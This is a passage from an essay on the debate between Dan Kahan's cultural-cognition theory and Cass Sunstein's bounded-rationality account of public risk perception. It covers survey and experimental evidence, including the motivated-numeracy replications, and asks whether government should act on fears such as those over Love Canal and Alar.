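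One merit of this explanation is that it also seeks to explain why some people are not afraid. A man who sees no danger in anything may be protecting his pride as much as a frightened neighbour is expressing a grievance. However, the evidence for the motive is indirect, because Kahan and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of answers. They left later research to establish which psychological processes produce that pattern.

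They also applied cultural cognition to experts. Sunstein's main remedy was to give more power to specialists whom politicians can't easily pressure, which is less attractive if the specialists' judgments also depend on their worldviews. According to Kahan and Braman, Slovic had found that toxicologists' cultural orientation helped explain whether they trusted animal studies as evidence that a chemical causes cancer in people. Much of the Alar dispute was about this question. The finding is a good reason to put specialists with different outlooks on the same panel. But their estimates may still be better than a layperson's, since a toxicologist can be influenced by a worldview and still know far more about doses.

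### The survey

The survey behind the review covered a broadly representative sample of 1,800 Americans, whom interviewers reached by dialling random telephone numbers. The researchers measured each person's worldview and asked what they believed about a wide range of dangers and policies. Kahan and Braman report these patterns:

| Belief | More common among | Less common among |
| --- | --- | --- |
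| Global warming, nuclear power and pollution are serious dangers | Egalitarians and communitarians | Hierarchical people and individualists |
| Gun control makes society safer | Egalitarians and communitarians | Hierarchical people and individualists |
| The death penalty deters crime | Hierarchical people and individualists | Egalitarians and communitarians |
| Street drugs seriously harm society | Hierarchical people and communitarians | Egalitarians and individualists |
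| Abortion endangers women's health | Hierarchical women | Egalitarian and individualist women |

These beliefs have little to do with one another logically. Yet people who doubted that gun control works often also doubted that the planet is warming, which would be surprising if each person were simply judging the evidence on each question as best they could.

The row on street drugs is evidence that the two scales do more than rename left and right. Hierarchical people and individualists are both usually on the right, and they agree about guns, but they disagreed about drugs.

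Kahan and Braman say that worldviews predicted people's beliefs about environmental dangers and guns better than any other characteristic they measured, including sex, race and political ideology. But the best predictor can still explain little. If worldview had a correlation of 0.3 with fear of pollution and every other characteristic had a much weaker one, worldview would be the best predictor but would account for only 9 per cent of the differences between people in that fear. Kahan later overstated the survey's results. In 2008 he wrote that egalitarians "uniformly" see nuclear power as dangerous, but in the survey people only tended to be more worried the more egalitarian they were.

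### Sunstein's objections to the evidence

Sunstein replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *Misfearing* (2006). He used "misfearing" to mean being afraid when there is no significant danger, or neglecting a serious one. He accepted that people's worldviews and fears are correlated, but questioned how much that shows.

One difficulty is that the word "serious" mixes fact with value. Two people may agree that an old dump will cause one case of cancer in their town over the next seventy years, but the one who is angry that a company caused it may call the risk serious while the other does not. A survey would record different risk perceptions, even though the two agree on the facts.

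This is a good objection to the questions about nuclear power and pollution. It is much weaker for the questions about guns and the death penalty, because whether a policy reduces crime is a question of fact. The objection also has a drawback for Sunstein, since officials have no error to correct if egalitarians who call nuclear power a serious risk are only stating a value. And his own definition of misfearing depends on the words "significant" and "serious", so to identify a case of it he has to decide how many deaths are significant as well as count them.

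Sunstein also pointed out that fears could shape worldviews, rather than the other way round. Kahan had already responded to this objection in the comments on his blog post, where he admitted that his confidence rested mainly on psychological theory. He could see how an egalitarian might come to distrust industry, but not how someone who feared nuclear power would conclude that parents should raise more sensitive sons. He also cited statistical modelling by the psychologist Ellen Peters, which fitted the data better when it assumed that culture influenced fear rather than the reverse.

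Kahan's answer is convincing for the hierarchical–egalitarian scale but weaker for the individualism scale. A person who becomes convinced that factories are poisoning the water has a reason to stop thinking that government interferes too much. Some of the link between individualism and a lack of fear may therefore come from people who see little for government to do because they see few dangers. If researchers asked about values and fears at the same time, they can't tell from a better-fitting model which came first. They would need to follow people for years, or change either values or fears and see what happens to the other.

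Sunstein's third complaint was that the survey concentrated on politically "hot" risks, when most risks are not. The evidence on death estimates supports him. The students' belief that tornadoes kill more people than asthma has no obvious egalitarian or hierarchical slant, and neither does most people's failure to realise how many die of strokes. Kahan and Braman chose many of their questions because they expected cultural groups to disagree about them, so their results can't show how common such disagreements are.

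But the hot risks are also the ones that legislatures argue about. As Kahan put it in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Sunstein had no explanation for why so many controversies divide one part of the public from another. If the cause were common mental errors, Kahan reasoned, the public should be on one side and the experts on the other. Sunstein needed more than the availability heuristic to explain divisions within the public, and he tried to provide it in *Misfearing*.

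### Is cultural cognition a kind of bounded rationality?

Sunstein's main reply was that cultural cognition comes mostly from bounded rationality and so is not a rival explanation. He thought two processes explained most of cultural cognition. One is social influence, in which people spend their time with others like themselves and pick up beliefs from them. The other is normative bias, his term for reading the facts to fit one's moral commitments. He allowed that concern for status might also play a part.

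Social influence can split a society even when nobody's values affect their answer. In the earlier example, neighbours each have one private clue about a waste site, which is right two times in three, and hear one another's verdicts. If enough of them speak, the circle will settle on the correct answer about four times in five. Two circles that judge the same site without listening to each other will therefore settle on opposite answers about 32 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2, doubled because either circle may be the wrong one).

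This cannot explain who ends up on which side. If chance alone decided, egalitarian circles would be frightened of some industrial hazards and calm about others, but in the survey egalitarians were more worried about all the environmental dangers in the table. Chance might still explain the division on one issue if political parties and national media join thousands of circles together, so that a single early chance event could set the direction for a whole country. It is a poor explanation for a whole set of issues on which the divisions fit each group's values. Kahan and his colleagues predicted those divisions, although anyone who followed American politics could have predicted most of them.

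So Sunstein needs normative bias to explain the direction, and normative bias is very close to what Kahan means by cultural cognition. By this point the two sides agree on much of the psychology. Kahan and Braman had called cultural commitments "a kind of heuristic" and had written about "debiasing" people so that they could accept sound information, which is practically Sunstein's position. Kahan moved away from this language after Sunstein used it against him.

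Kahan's better argument is about motive. A person who dismisses global warming to keep the respect of friends may not be short of time, information or mental capacity, the limits that define bounded rationality. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate but may greatly affect how friends treat that person, so someone with unlimited time and a perfect memory might make the same choice. Kuran and Sunstein made a similar point in 1999, when they called concern for one's reputation normal.

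In 2008 Kahan also answered the cascade theory. He accepted that fears are self-reinforcing, but said this happens mainly among people with the same commitments, who have good reason to consult one another about what a danger means for them. This is an important correction to any account in which alarm spreads through a whole population, but the process can still be called a cascade. Egalitarians who learn from other egalitarians that a chemical is deadly may all be relying on the same two or three early opinions, just as the neighbours did.

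Kahan and Slovic (2006) separated two questions in their short rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*. They answered that bounded rationality does not explain cultural cognition, and that beliefs that come from cultural cognition should "sometimes" guide the law.

Why someone holds a belief and whether it is true are separate questions, since a belief can be understandable, even sensible for the person who holds it, and still be false. Sunstein replied to the charge of being undemocratic by saying that officials do wrong when they neglect people's values, but not when they ignore "errors of fact." Under this rule, officials would treat a gun owner who accepts the accident figures differently from one who denies them, whatever the origin of their views. This leaves open whether a democratic government can divide citizens' views in this way.

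Kahan and Slovic's "no" was also premature. Kahan recalled in 2016 that, at the time of the exchange, he and his colleagues had not been sure whether Sunstein's explanation was right, and nobody had tested it. They spent much of the next decade testing it.

### Can emotion perceive what a risk means?

Kahan developed the argument in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*. On the view he attributes to Sunstein, people who lack the time or ability to work out a risk use their feelings as a shortcut, and those feelings often mislead them. Kahan proposed that emotion also lets people recognise how a danger bears on what they value, which calculation cannot do.

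Kahan took this idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as judgments of value. When people grieve, for example, they recognise the importance of someone who has died. A person who felt nothing would not fully understand the loss. Kahan also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion. They had trouble recognising what might affect the things they cared about, and so lacked the motivation to act.

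Applied to risk, the argument is most persuasive when a choice clearly has a meaning apart from the number of deaths it causes. Some opponents of nuclear power object to leaving poisonous waste for future generations. Kahan says their objection concerns what leaving the problem to others shows about us, so an analyst doesn't answer it by saying that those generations will probably find a solution and including that probability in a cost-benefit calculation. He seems right about that, but he goes too far in suggesting that a government that deliberately excluded such feelings would resemble Damasio's patients. Officials can reject a frightened person's estimate of the odds and still consider why the person is angry.

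Kahan then reinterprets the evidence for probability neglect. An individualist may worry more about being defenceless than about being shot, and go on worrying as the evidence against guns mounts. Sunstein would say this person is ignoring the odds, but Kahan says the person cares about honour, which does not depend on the odds. This explanation is plausible for guns but not for the experiments in which people neglected the odds of an electric shock, because a brief, harmless shock in a laboratory has no bearing on anyone's honour or ideal society.

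To test the two theories against each other, Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues studied attitudes to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a very small scale. Kahan reasoned that if feelings substitute for information, they should matter most to people who know least, but if they help people see how a technology bears on their values, they should matter more once people know enough about it to tell. About 80 per cent of the participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but nearly 90 per cent still had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. The researchers gave some participants information before asking for their views.

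People's feelings about nanotechnology predicted their view of its risks more strongly among those who already knew something about it. Feelings also mattered more among participants who had received the information than among those who had not. Kahan had expected both results.

Information might have strengthened the correlation between feelings and perceived risk simply by giving people something to have an opinion about. Many people who had never heard of nanotechnology must have been guessing when they answered, and guesses weaken any correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 among people with real opinions. If half of the uninformed group answer at random, the correlation in that group will fall to about 0.3, even if feelings affect everyone else in it just as strongly. The result does count against the idea that knowing more makes people less emotional, but it doesn't show that people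 were perceiving anything through their emotions. Kahan himself said that the study was "definitely not" conclusive.

Kahan doesn't think emotions are always right, either. He gives the example of a patient who accepts the ordinary dangers of surgery but is terrified of catching HIV from the surgeon. Kahan suggests this fear may express contempt for the kinds of people the patient associates with AIDS, and he doubts that the law should respect it. The fear reveals something about the patient's values, but someone still has to judge whether those values deserve any weight and find out how often surgeons infect their patients.

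## Has the evidence for cultural cognition held up, and does it reach Love Canal and Alar?

Kahan and his colleagues tested cultural cognition in experiments and surveys after 2006, and other researchers then tried to repeat some of their results. The finding that people judge evidence on disputed topics partly by whether it suits their side has mostly held up, but the bolder claim that people who reason well do this more has held up much less well. Nearly all of this work concerns topics on which people disagree, whereas people across the political spectrum seem to have shared the alarm over waste sites.

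### Choosing whom to believe

Kahan and Braman thought that trust was the main link between people's values and their beliefs about danger. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Braman tested this by telling some participants that a fictional scientist with impressive credentials thought a risk was high, and telling others that he thought it was low. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste and concealed handguns. People were much more likely to accept him as an expert when his conclusion fitted their worldview. That would explain how both sides of a dispute can sincerely believe that most scientists agree with them.

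In the dispute over vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, the theory predicts that hierarchical people and individualists will be the frightened ones, because the vaccine seems to condone sex outside traditional norms and a compulsory programme overrides individual choice. For *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn’t, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) asked 1,538 American adults about the vaccine's risks and benefits. 254 answered without reading any arguments, and 252 first read arguments for and against compulsory vaccination. The other 1,032 read arguments from fictional policy experts designed to seem hierarchical, egalitarian, individualist or communitarian.

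Reading both sides drove the cultural groups further apart. According to Fierce Biotech's *Who's Afraid of the HPV Vaccine?*, the values people perceived in the experts had an even bigger effect. The researchers questioned the third group in August 2007, four months after the other two, while the controversy was ongoing. Comparisons between that group and the others are therefore less reliable than comparisons within it.

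The vaccine result raises a doubt about the Risk Information Site that Kuran and Sunstein proposed, which would have presented both sides wherever scientists disagreed. But information doesn't always divide people. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach reported an experiment in which about half of 6,301 Americans read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change. The readers' estimates of how many scientists agree rose by 17 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the control group. Their belief that humans cause global warming rose by 0.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07.

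People in the experiment changed their minds much more about what scientists think than about the climate. Still, van der Linden and colleagues say that they and several other teams have found no political group in which such messages backfire on average. They regard the choice between culture and information as a false dilemma. In *Reply to ‘Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma’*, Kahan and Carpenter defended their position by citing the National Academy of Sciences, which counted the debunking of the "deficit model", which blames political conflict on ignorance of science, among the most important achievements of laboratory research. Ignorance could be a poor explanation of the conflict even if people learn something from being told the facts.

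### Do better reasoners agree more?

Sunstein's account seems to predict that people with opposite worldviews will agree more as their reasoning improves. If people adopt their group's view because they know little science or find numbers difficult, those with more knowledge and skill should depend on the group less.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, checked this with a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. They asked basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and set fourteen problems to measure numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one, participants had to work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten cents comes to mind first. Participants then rated the risk of climate change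 from 0 to 10.

People who were both egalitarian and communitarian gave an average rating of 7.4, and people who were both hierarchical and individualist gave 3.15. As science literacy and numeracy increased, concern rose slightly in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly in the second (−0.12). The gap was therefore widest among the people best equipped to understand the evidence. The researchers also found a widening gap over nuclear power.

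On Sunstein's account, the gap should have narrowed. Kahan and colleagues proposed instead that skilled reasoners are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it. Their example is an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who might lose friends by voicing concern about climate change. The worker comes to believe what the others believe, unlike doubters in a reputational cascade, who knowingly hide their doubts.

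The widening was small, however. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, moving from one standard deviation below average in skill to one above would raise the egalitarian communitarians' rating by 0.4 points and lower the hierarchical individualists' rating by 0.6. A gap of about four points would grow by one. Nearly all of the disagreement was already present among people with poor scores. Because the study was a survey, it also can't show that people used their skill to defend their group. People who know more science may also have read more political argument.

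Sunstein also has a partial answer, since normative bias, his name for reading facts to fit one's morals, need not fade as people get better at arithmetic. The survey counts against the idea that people use cultural cognition as a substitute for knowledge and calculation. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that cultural cognition leads people into error, and Kahan and his colleagues accept much of that claim. They say that collective welfare suffers greatly when many people form beliefs this way. Slovic was one of those colleagues, and in 2006 he and Kahan had objected to Sunstein's readiness to treat such beliefs as mistakes.

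### A sum about gun control

The best-known evidence for the stronger claim is an experiment in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), which gave people a table of made-up results and asked what it showed. For some the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The figures below, from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, show why the problem is hard. Participants would have had to calculate the last column from the others.

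| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

In the table, gun control is associated with less crime, because crime rose in a smaller share of the cities that have it. A quick reader concludes the opposite after seeing that crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and 107 without it. The first number is larger because the table includes more cities with gun control.

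Numerate people did much better than others when the table was about skin cream. When it was about guns, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate people were therefore the most divided about what the same numbers showed.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found that people in general favoured their own side, but did not find that numerate people did so more. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues used the hierarchy and individualism scales with 746 Western Europeans and a table about immigration. They reported reproducing the effect, but did not find its surprising part, greater polarization among numerate people. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire and colleagues found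 no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans on tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

Researchers disagree about which attempts to replicate the motivated numeracy result failed. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) among the failures. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class it as mixed. By their count, one independent team had reproduced the original result, six had failed to and three had mixed results.

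Kahan and Peters had objected that many replications used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore consulted one of the original researchers about whom to sample, and recruited 2,355 Americans from a high-quality representative panel, about twice as many as in the original study. They reused the original study's numbers but applied them to five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

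Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the answer suited their politics as when it didn't. On gun control, the original topic, the result leaned the other way, with a political bias of about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance.

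This is strong evidence against the claim that numerate people are more partisan when they interpret data, but it doesn't fully vindicate Sunstein. Skill reduced mistakes, as he would expect, but across the five topics it did not reduce the advantage people got from a politically welcome answer. The replication doesn't undermine the 2012 survey, because that survey measured opinions about the climate rather than people's ability to read a table. It does weaken Kahan's explanation of why those opinions diverged.

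### Motive or background belief?

People can disagree about the same evidence without distorting it to suit their values. In *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*, Davies contrasts cultural cognition with the hypothesis that people on the left and right have different background beliefs, which make different conclusions reasonable.

Suppose two people think a dump is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and then an agency reports that it is safe. One believes the agency is right four times in five, and so lowers the chance of danger to 20 per cent. The other believes the agency often covers things up and is right only two times in five, and so raises the chance to 60 per cent. Both have updated correctly, given what they believe about the agency. By 1980, after the state's mixed messages, many residents of Love Canal had reason to think like the second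 person.

The same reasoning complicates the experiment on experts. Someone already confident that a risk is serious has some reason to doubt a scientist who calls it trivial, just as most patients would doubt a doctor who called smoking harmless. Whether the person's initial confidence was justified is a separate question.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prior beliefs from that of political identity. People were 6 points more accurate when the table agreed with what they already believed about the topic. After allowing for this, they were still 8 points more accurate when the table suited their political identity. Prior beliefs about the topic therefore don't explain the whole bias, although the researchers could not measure every background belief that might matter.

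People may also fall back on their beliefs because the calculation is hard. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) used a table about whether Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism in German towns. In their first experiment, with 974 people in Britain, they explained how to do the calculation, and the bias fell only slightly. In a second, they supplied the percentages, and it fell substantially. An earlier team had made the numbers in such tables more clear-cut, which did little to reduce the bias, but its participants still had to work out the percentages themselves.

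This supports Sunstein more than Kahan. People determined to protect their identity could have rejected the percentages too, yet many accepted a conclusion they disliked once they could see it. At Love Canal, the health department didn't explain its figures. A clearer comparison might have reassured some parents, if they trusted the people who collected the data.

### What does an answer express?

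Kahan himself later raised a problem with many surveys of belief. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, he looked at how Americans answer a true-or-false question on whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with an average understanding of science, those who were not very religious had about an 80 per cent chance of answering "true", compared with about 30 per cent for those who were relatively religious. The difference disappeared when researchers began the question with "According to the theory of evolution".

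The religious participants evidently knew what the theory said. Kahan concluded that the original question measured people's identity, and that questions about belief in climate change often do the same. Using better measures, he found little disagreement between cultural groups about what climate scientists have established.

Sunstein had made a related complaint in 2006, that calling a risk "serious" mixes fact with value. Kahan's work on evolution supports him, and it also makes the 2012 survey harder to interpret. The numerate hierarchical individualists may have sincerely seen less climate risk, or they may have been better at recognising which answer people like them were supposed to give. Kahan and colleagues defended their 0-to-10 scale by arguing that such ratings correlate highly with more specific factual beliefs. But if people also use factual questions to express their identity,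 that correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Risks that do not divide people

Sunstein had also complained that Kahan studied only politically "hot" risks. Kahan came to agree that this was a serious fault in the field, which he called "ignoring the denominator" in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*. A researcher who looks only at disputes can't tell what causes them, because the same factors may be present in the many cases where nobody is arguing.

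In a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans, political outlook accounted for between 25 and 42 per cent of the variation in how risky people thought global warming, private gun ownership and fracking were. It accounted for about 1 per cent or less for each of six other risks: nanotechnology, genetically modified food, mobile phones, power lines, artificial food colourings and artificial sweeteners.

The last two are the closest to Alar, since they concern food chemicals that some people suspect of causing cancer. If conservatives and liberals hardly differed over sweeteners in 2014, it would be surprising if worldview explained much of the fear of sprayed apples in 1989. The comparison is indirect, because the survey measured political outlook instead of worldview and took place twenty-five years later.

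Kahan also uses risks that don't divide the public as evidence against Sunstein. If the public is so easily frightened, Kahan asks, why do people accept medical X-rays, when the word "radiation" makes them uneasy and half of them think atoms are smaller than electrons? Environmental activists tried for more than a decade to frighten people about nanotechnology and failed. Opponents of genetically modified food campaigned for twenty years, spent $25 million on referendums in three liberal states, and lost them all. By then, fewer than half of Americans knew such food was on sale.

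Kuran and Sunstein never said that every campaign succeeds, but these failures suggest that an availability entrepreneur needs more than money and a frightening story. The NRDC could point out that the EPA had once proposed banning Alar, whereas campaigners against genetically modified food faced repeated scientific reviews that had found it as safe as ordinary food. Campaigners may do better when their claims have some basis, and a theory built from a few successful scares will not account for this.

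### Why would both sides fear a waste dump?

Kuran and Sunstein report that 80 per cent of Americans favoured prompt action on waste sites. Cultural cognition is a theory of why people disagree, so it doesn't obviously explain a majority that large.

Worldview could still have affected support, even with 80 per cent of the public in favour of action. Suppose that half the public leaned towards individualism and half towards communitarianism. If every communitarian favoured action, 60 per cent of individualists must have favoured it too, so the gap could have been as much as 40 points. Some difference is likely, since Kahan's national survey found egalitarians and communitarians more worried about pollution in general. But most individualists would still have wanted action, even though, according to Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, they have a motive to deny that industry is dangerous. On climate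 change, by contrast, the average ratings of Kahan's two opposed groups fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

A defender of the theory could say that buried waste offends each group for a different reason. Individualists may see it as an invasion of a family's property, egalitarians as a company's abuse of ordinary people, and hierarchical communitarians as a threat to the home. That is plausible, and answers to the right survey questions could support it. Without such answers, the explanation is too convenient, because if the theory can explain agreement as easily as disagreement, neither is evidence for it.

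Kahan's later work suggests a better answer. He argues that nobody can check more than a tiny part of the science they depend on, so people learn to recognise what scientists know from how those around them behave. Most parents give their children pasteurised milk because everyone else does, and they are right to. Divisions appear only when something disrupts this process, for example when a position on climate change becomes a sign of group membership.

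On this account, Americans agreed about waste sites because hardly anything in their surroundings gave them reason to disagree. Officials had declared an emergency at Love Canal, and people's neighbours were worried. But this process closely resembles an informational cascade. Kahan calls it rational, as Kuran and Sunstein had.

They differ on how often it goes wrong. Kahan writes mainly about cases in which the public converges on the best available evidence, adding in brackets "or at least converged on something". He says much less about a public that agrees on something false, which Kuran and Sunstein say happened with waste sites. As the example of the six neighbours showed, two unlucky clues can mislead a whole group, whatever its members value.

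Cultural cognition is more useful for explaining how people interpreted Love Canal and Alar afterwards than how they reacted at the time. A frightened parent in 1989 didn't need a particular worldview to pour away apple juice. Afterwards, though, *Reason* and Lois Gibbs's group each found support for their own politics in the same follow-up studies of Love Canal residents. Similarly, readers who dislike regulation will find Wildavsky credible on Alar, while those who distrust chemical companies will prefer the NRDC.

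## Should government act on a fear that experts think mistaken?

Officials often have to respond to a fear before anyone knows whether it comes from values or from a mistake. Sunstein disagreed with Kahan's group about both psychology and what officials owe frightened citizens, so agreeing on the psychology would not have ended the argument.

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein wrote that democratic governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". His case for giving experts more power has three premises:

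- Officials in a democracy should follow people's values but need not follow their mistakes about facts.
- Many public demands for regulation rest on mistakes about the size of a risk.
- Experts who compare costs with benefits can correct those mistakes and leave the values in place.

If all of these are true, officials can overrule a frightened public without being undemocratic, because people would presumably withdraw their demand once they saw the error.

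Sunstein used two examples in his reply to Kahan's group: a speed limit, and a risk that people put at 1 in 500,000 when it is really 1 in 500. Unlike the misjudged risk, the speed limit raises a question of values. Suppose, for illustration, that a lower limit would save 20 lives a year and add 10 million hours to drivers' journeys. That is 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, for each life saved. Voters can disagree about whether the delay is worth it, and engineers can't settle that disagreement. Officials should follow the voters here, even if an economist would have chosen differently.

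Suppose 50,000 people face the misjudged risk. They estimate that it will probably kill nobody (0.1 deaths on average), but the true expected number is 100. If they turn down a filter, that doesn't show they would accept 100 deaths, because they don't know the risk is that high. An official who went along with them would be acting on a preference that most of them would drop once they learned the true risk.

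This example is easier for Sunstein than Love Canal, because the people in it are too calm. Suppose instead that residents put the risk at 1 in 500, which implies 100 deaths, and experts put it at 1 in 500,000, which implies 0.1. Under Sunstein's rule, officials would still follow the experts, but now people may die if the experts are wrong. An official who is 99 per cent sure the experts are right, and gives the residents' estimate the remaining 1 per cent, should expect about 1.1 deaths (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100), eleven times the experts' figure. Officials therefore need very good grounds before they dismiss a fear as mistaken.

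### Would people change their minds?

Kahan's group doubted that correcting people's beliefs would change what they want. They argued as follows:

- People form beliefs about a danger partly to fit their view of how society should be ordered.
- Someone who learns that such a belief is false will usually keep the same policy view, because the commitment behind it has not changed.
- Experts know more than the public about the size of risks, but they have no special knowledge of what kind of society the law should favour.

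Kahan and colleagues concluded that expert cost-benefit analysis "systematically detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society". When legislators debate a gun law, for example, they can argue openly about self-reliance and about how far neighbours should have to trust one another. If an agency instead publishes the number of lives that a ban would save, someone has already decided that only deaths count. Voters weren't asked about that decision and can't easily see it.

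The most important claim is that people would keep their policy views. Kahan's gun-control survey is weak evidence for it, because few of the opponents who said they would keep theirs can have expected gun control to reduce crime.

Kahan also doubted that government should always enact such commitments. In a blog post, he argued that a liberal state is not supposed to endorse one group's vision of the good life. If egalitarians want gun control mainly because they dislike what guns stand for, a law that satisfies them puts the state's authority behind their contempt for gun owners. The language of costs and benefits might therefore be useful, because it lets government decide about guns without declaring whose way of life has won. Kahan had made a similar argument in 1999, when he suggested that talk of deterrence helps keep cultural conflict out of debates on the death penalty. He jokingly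 wondered whether keeping such conflict out of debate was also Sunstein's "secret ambition".

This is an odd defence, because it praises cost-benefit analysis for hiding what Kahan accuses it of hiding. It also works only if the losing side believes the language is neutral. By 2007 Kahan thought that the losing side usually did not, and that it heard its opponents' claims of neutrality as smugness.

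### What people would want if they knew the facts

In *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, Christiansen and Hallsson (2017) find fault with both positions. They consider cases in which the public wants something restricted because people believe it is dangerous, but scientists agree that it is not. They accept that government need not respond to beliefs that conflict with established science, since otherwise there would be no standard of right and wrong about facts.

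But Sunstein's rule doesn't cover every belief. If the evidence doesn't settle whether gun control saves lives, neither answer is a blunder. Scientists can't choose between them on scientific grounds, so public opinion may play a part in the choice.

A demand for regulation also mixes facts with values, so Christiansen and Hallsson restate Sunstein's rule to say that government should respond to the preferences people would have if their factual beliefs were true. They find this ideal attractive but hard to apply. Suppose a resident supports a $10 million filter because she thinks it will save 100 lives, at $100,000 each, but it will save 0.1 lives on average, at $100 million per life. If she knew this, she might want no filter, or a cheaper one, or the same one because she thinks polluters should clean up regardless of the risk. Government can find out that she is mistaken much more easily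 than it can find out which of these she would want.

Sunstein thought cost-benefit analysis could answer this question. Analysts take the size of a risk from science, and the value of reducing it from what people will pay to avoid it or demand for bearing it. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death for $60 a year, they receive a total of $6 million for one expected death, so analysts value a life at $6 million.

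Christiansen and Hallsson give three reasons to doubt that such figures capture people's values. First, analysts take a price from the job market and apply it to risks where it may not fit. A roofer who accepts $60 for a dangerous job has not agreed to let a chemical company create the same risk in the roofer's basement. Second, the biases that Sunstein wants to remove also affect what people say they would pay. His own arsenic experiment is a good example, although Christiansen and Hallsson don't use it. In its plain version, the average amounts that Chicago students said they would pay imply that a life is worth $71 million for the smaller risk and $19.4 million for the larger one. Third, many people protest against such surveys by naming zero or an absurdly large sum. Analysts usually discard these answers, and with them the views of people who reject pricing altogether.

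Officials face what Christiansen and Hallsson call the "responsiveness dilemma". If they follow the public's fears, they give too much weight to false beliefs, but if they leave the decision to analysts, they give too little weight to the public's values.

Kahan's theory might seem to offer a way out, by giving officials a reason to follow the public's fears. Christiansen and Hallsson consider four versions of that argument:

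| Why officials might have to follow culturally shaped fears | Christiansen and Hallsson's answer |
| --- | --- |
| People would want the same policy even if they knew the facts | Reducing people's bias does shift their policy views, and a preference that no fact could change may not deserve support |
| Changing people's beliefs would also change the values behind them | This makes cost-benefit analysis a worse guide, but doesn't make present fears a better one |
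| Officials override a group's values when they reject the policy it wants | If the group wants the policy because of a false belief, it might accept the officials' choice once it knew the truth |
| Officials override a group's values when they deny its factual beliefs | Officials would then be disrespecting the group even while enacting the policy it wanted |

Some evidence from Kahan's side supports Christiansen and Hallsson on the first version. Kahan and Braman studied how people judged self-defence cases and found that values influenced verdicts through beliefs about the facts. If that is typical, correcting the beliefs should often change the verdicts.

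Christiansen and Hallsson are also suspicious of people whose policy views would survive any correction. If a hierarchical individualist accepted that a factory's emissions were making its neighbours seriously ill and still opposed any limit, it would be hard to explain this except by indifference to the neighbours. Christiansen and Hallsson conclude that only a general hostility to industry could explain why an egalitarian who accepted that the emissions were harmless would still want to restrict them.

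The second conclusion is too quick, because a family may object to finding a company's waste under its garden even if the waste is harmless, on the grounds that nobody asked permission to put it there. The family can object for this reason without being mistaken about chemistry or disliking business. Christiansen and Hallsson do allow that someone who merely overestimated a real risk can reasonably still want strict rules, for instance because that person cares much more about health than about profits.

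In a passage that Christiansen and Hallsson quote, Kahan and Slovic conceded that if they had seemed to think democracy requires respect for every culturally grounded belief about risk, however misguided, "we overstated our position". They still held that a commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing such perceptions" as bounded rationality. This position is much closer to Sunstein's rule than their review had suggested, although they and Sunstein would still disagree about who should apply it.

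Christiansen and Hallsson also answer Kahan's worry that government might impose one group's worldview. Even if the evidence on gun control is inconclusive, the state must either restrict guns or not, and either choice will suit somebody's worldview. The two choices can't both be illegitimate, because then no government could act legitimately. A law that government can justify with reasons everyone shares, and with facts that science allows, does not become illiberal just because one group welcomes those facts. On this view, government does not need to disguise the conflict in the language of economics.

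### Asking people again

The surest way to learn what people would want if they knew the facts is to help them accept the facts and then ask. Christiansen and Hallsson think Kahan's research is most useful here. Kahan argued that officials should present information about a risk in a way that affirms the values of several groups at once. He cites, for example, tradable pollution permits, which made clean-air policy acceptable to people who favour markets as well as those who distrust industry.

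Some experimental evidence supports this. Hierarchical individualists took a study about the dangers of climate change more seriously if they had first read about geoengineering, which means using technology to deliberately alter the climate. The prospect of a technical remedy let them accept the danger without accepting new limits on business.

The method can also win people's agreement without giving them much. Kahan admired a French law that allowed abortion in an "emergency", a word meant to reassure conservatives. Christiansen and Hallsson point out that the law did not define an emergency and let nobody question a woman's statement that she was in one. People who seriously objected to abortion in other circumstances therefore gained nothing beyond the wording. Kahan called it "an open question" whether his approach would succeed.

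### Disputes inside the numbers

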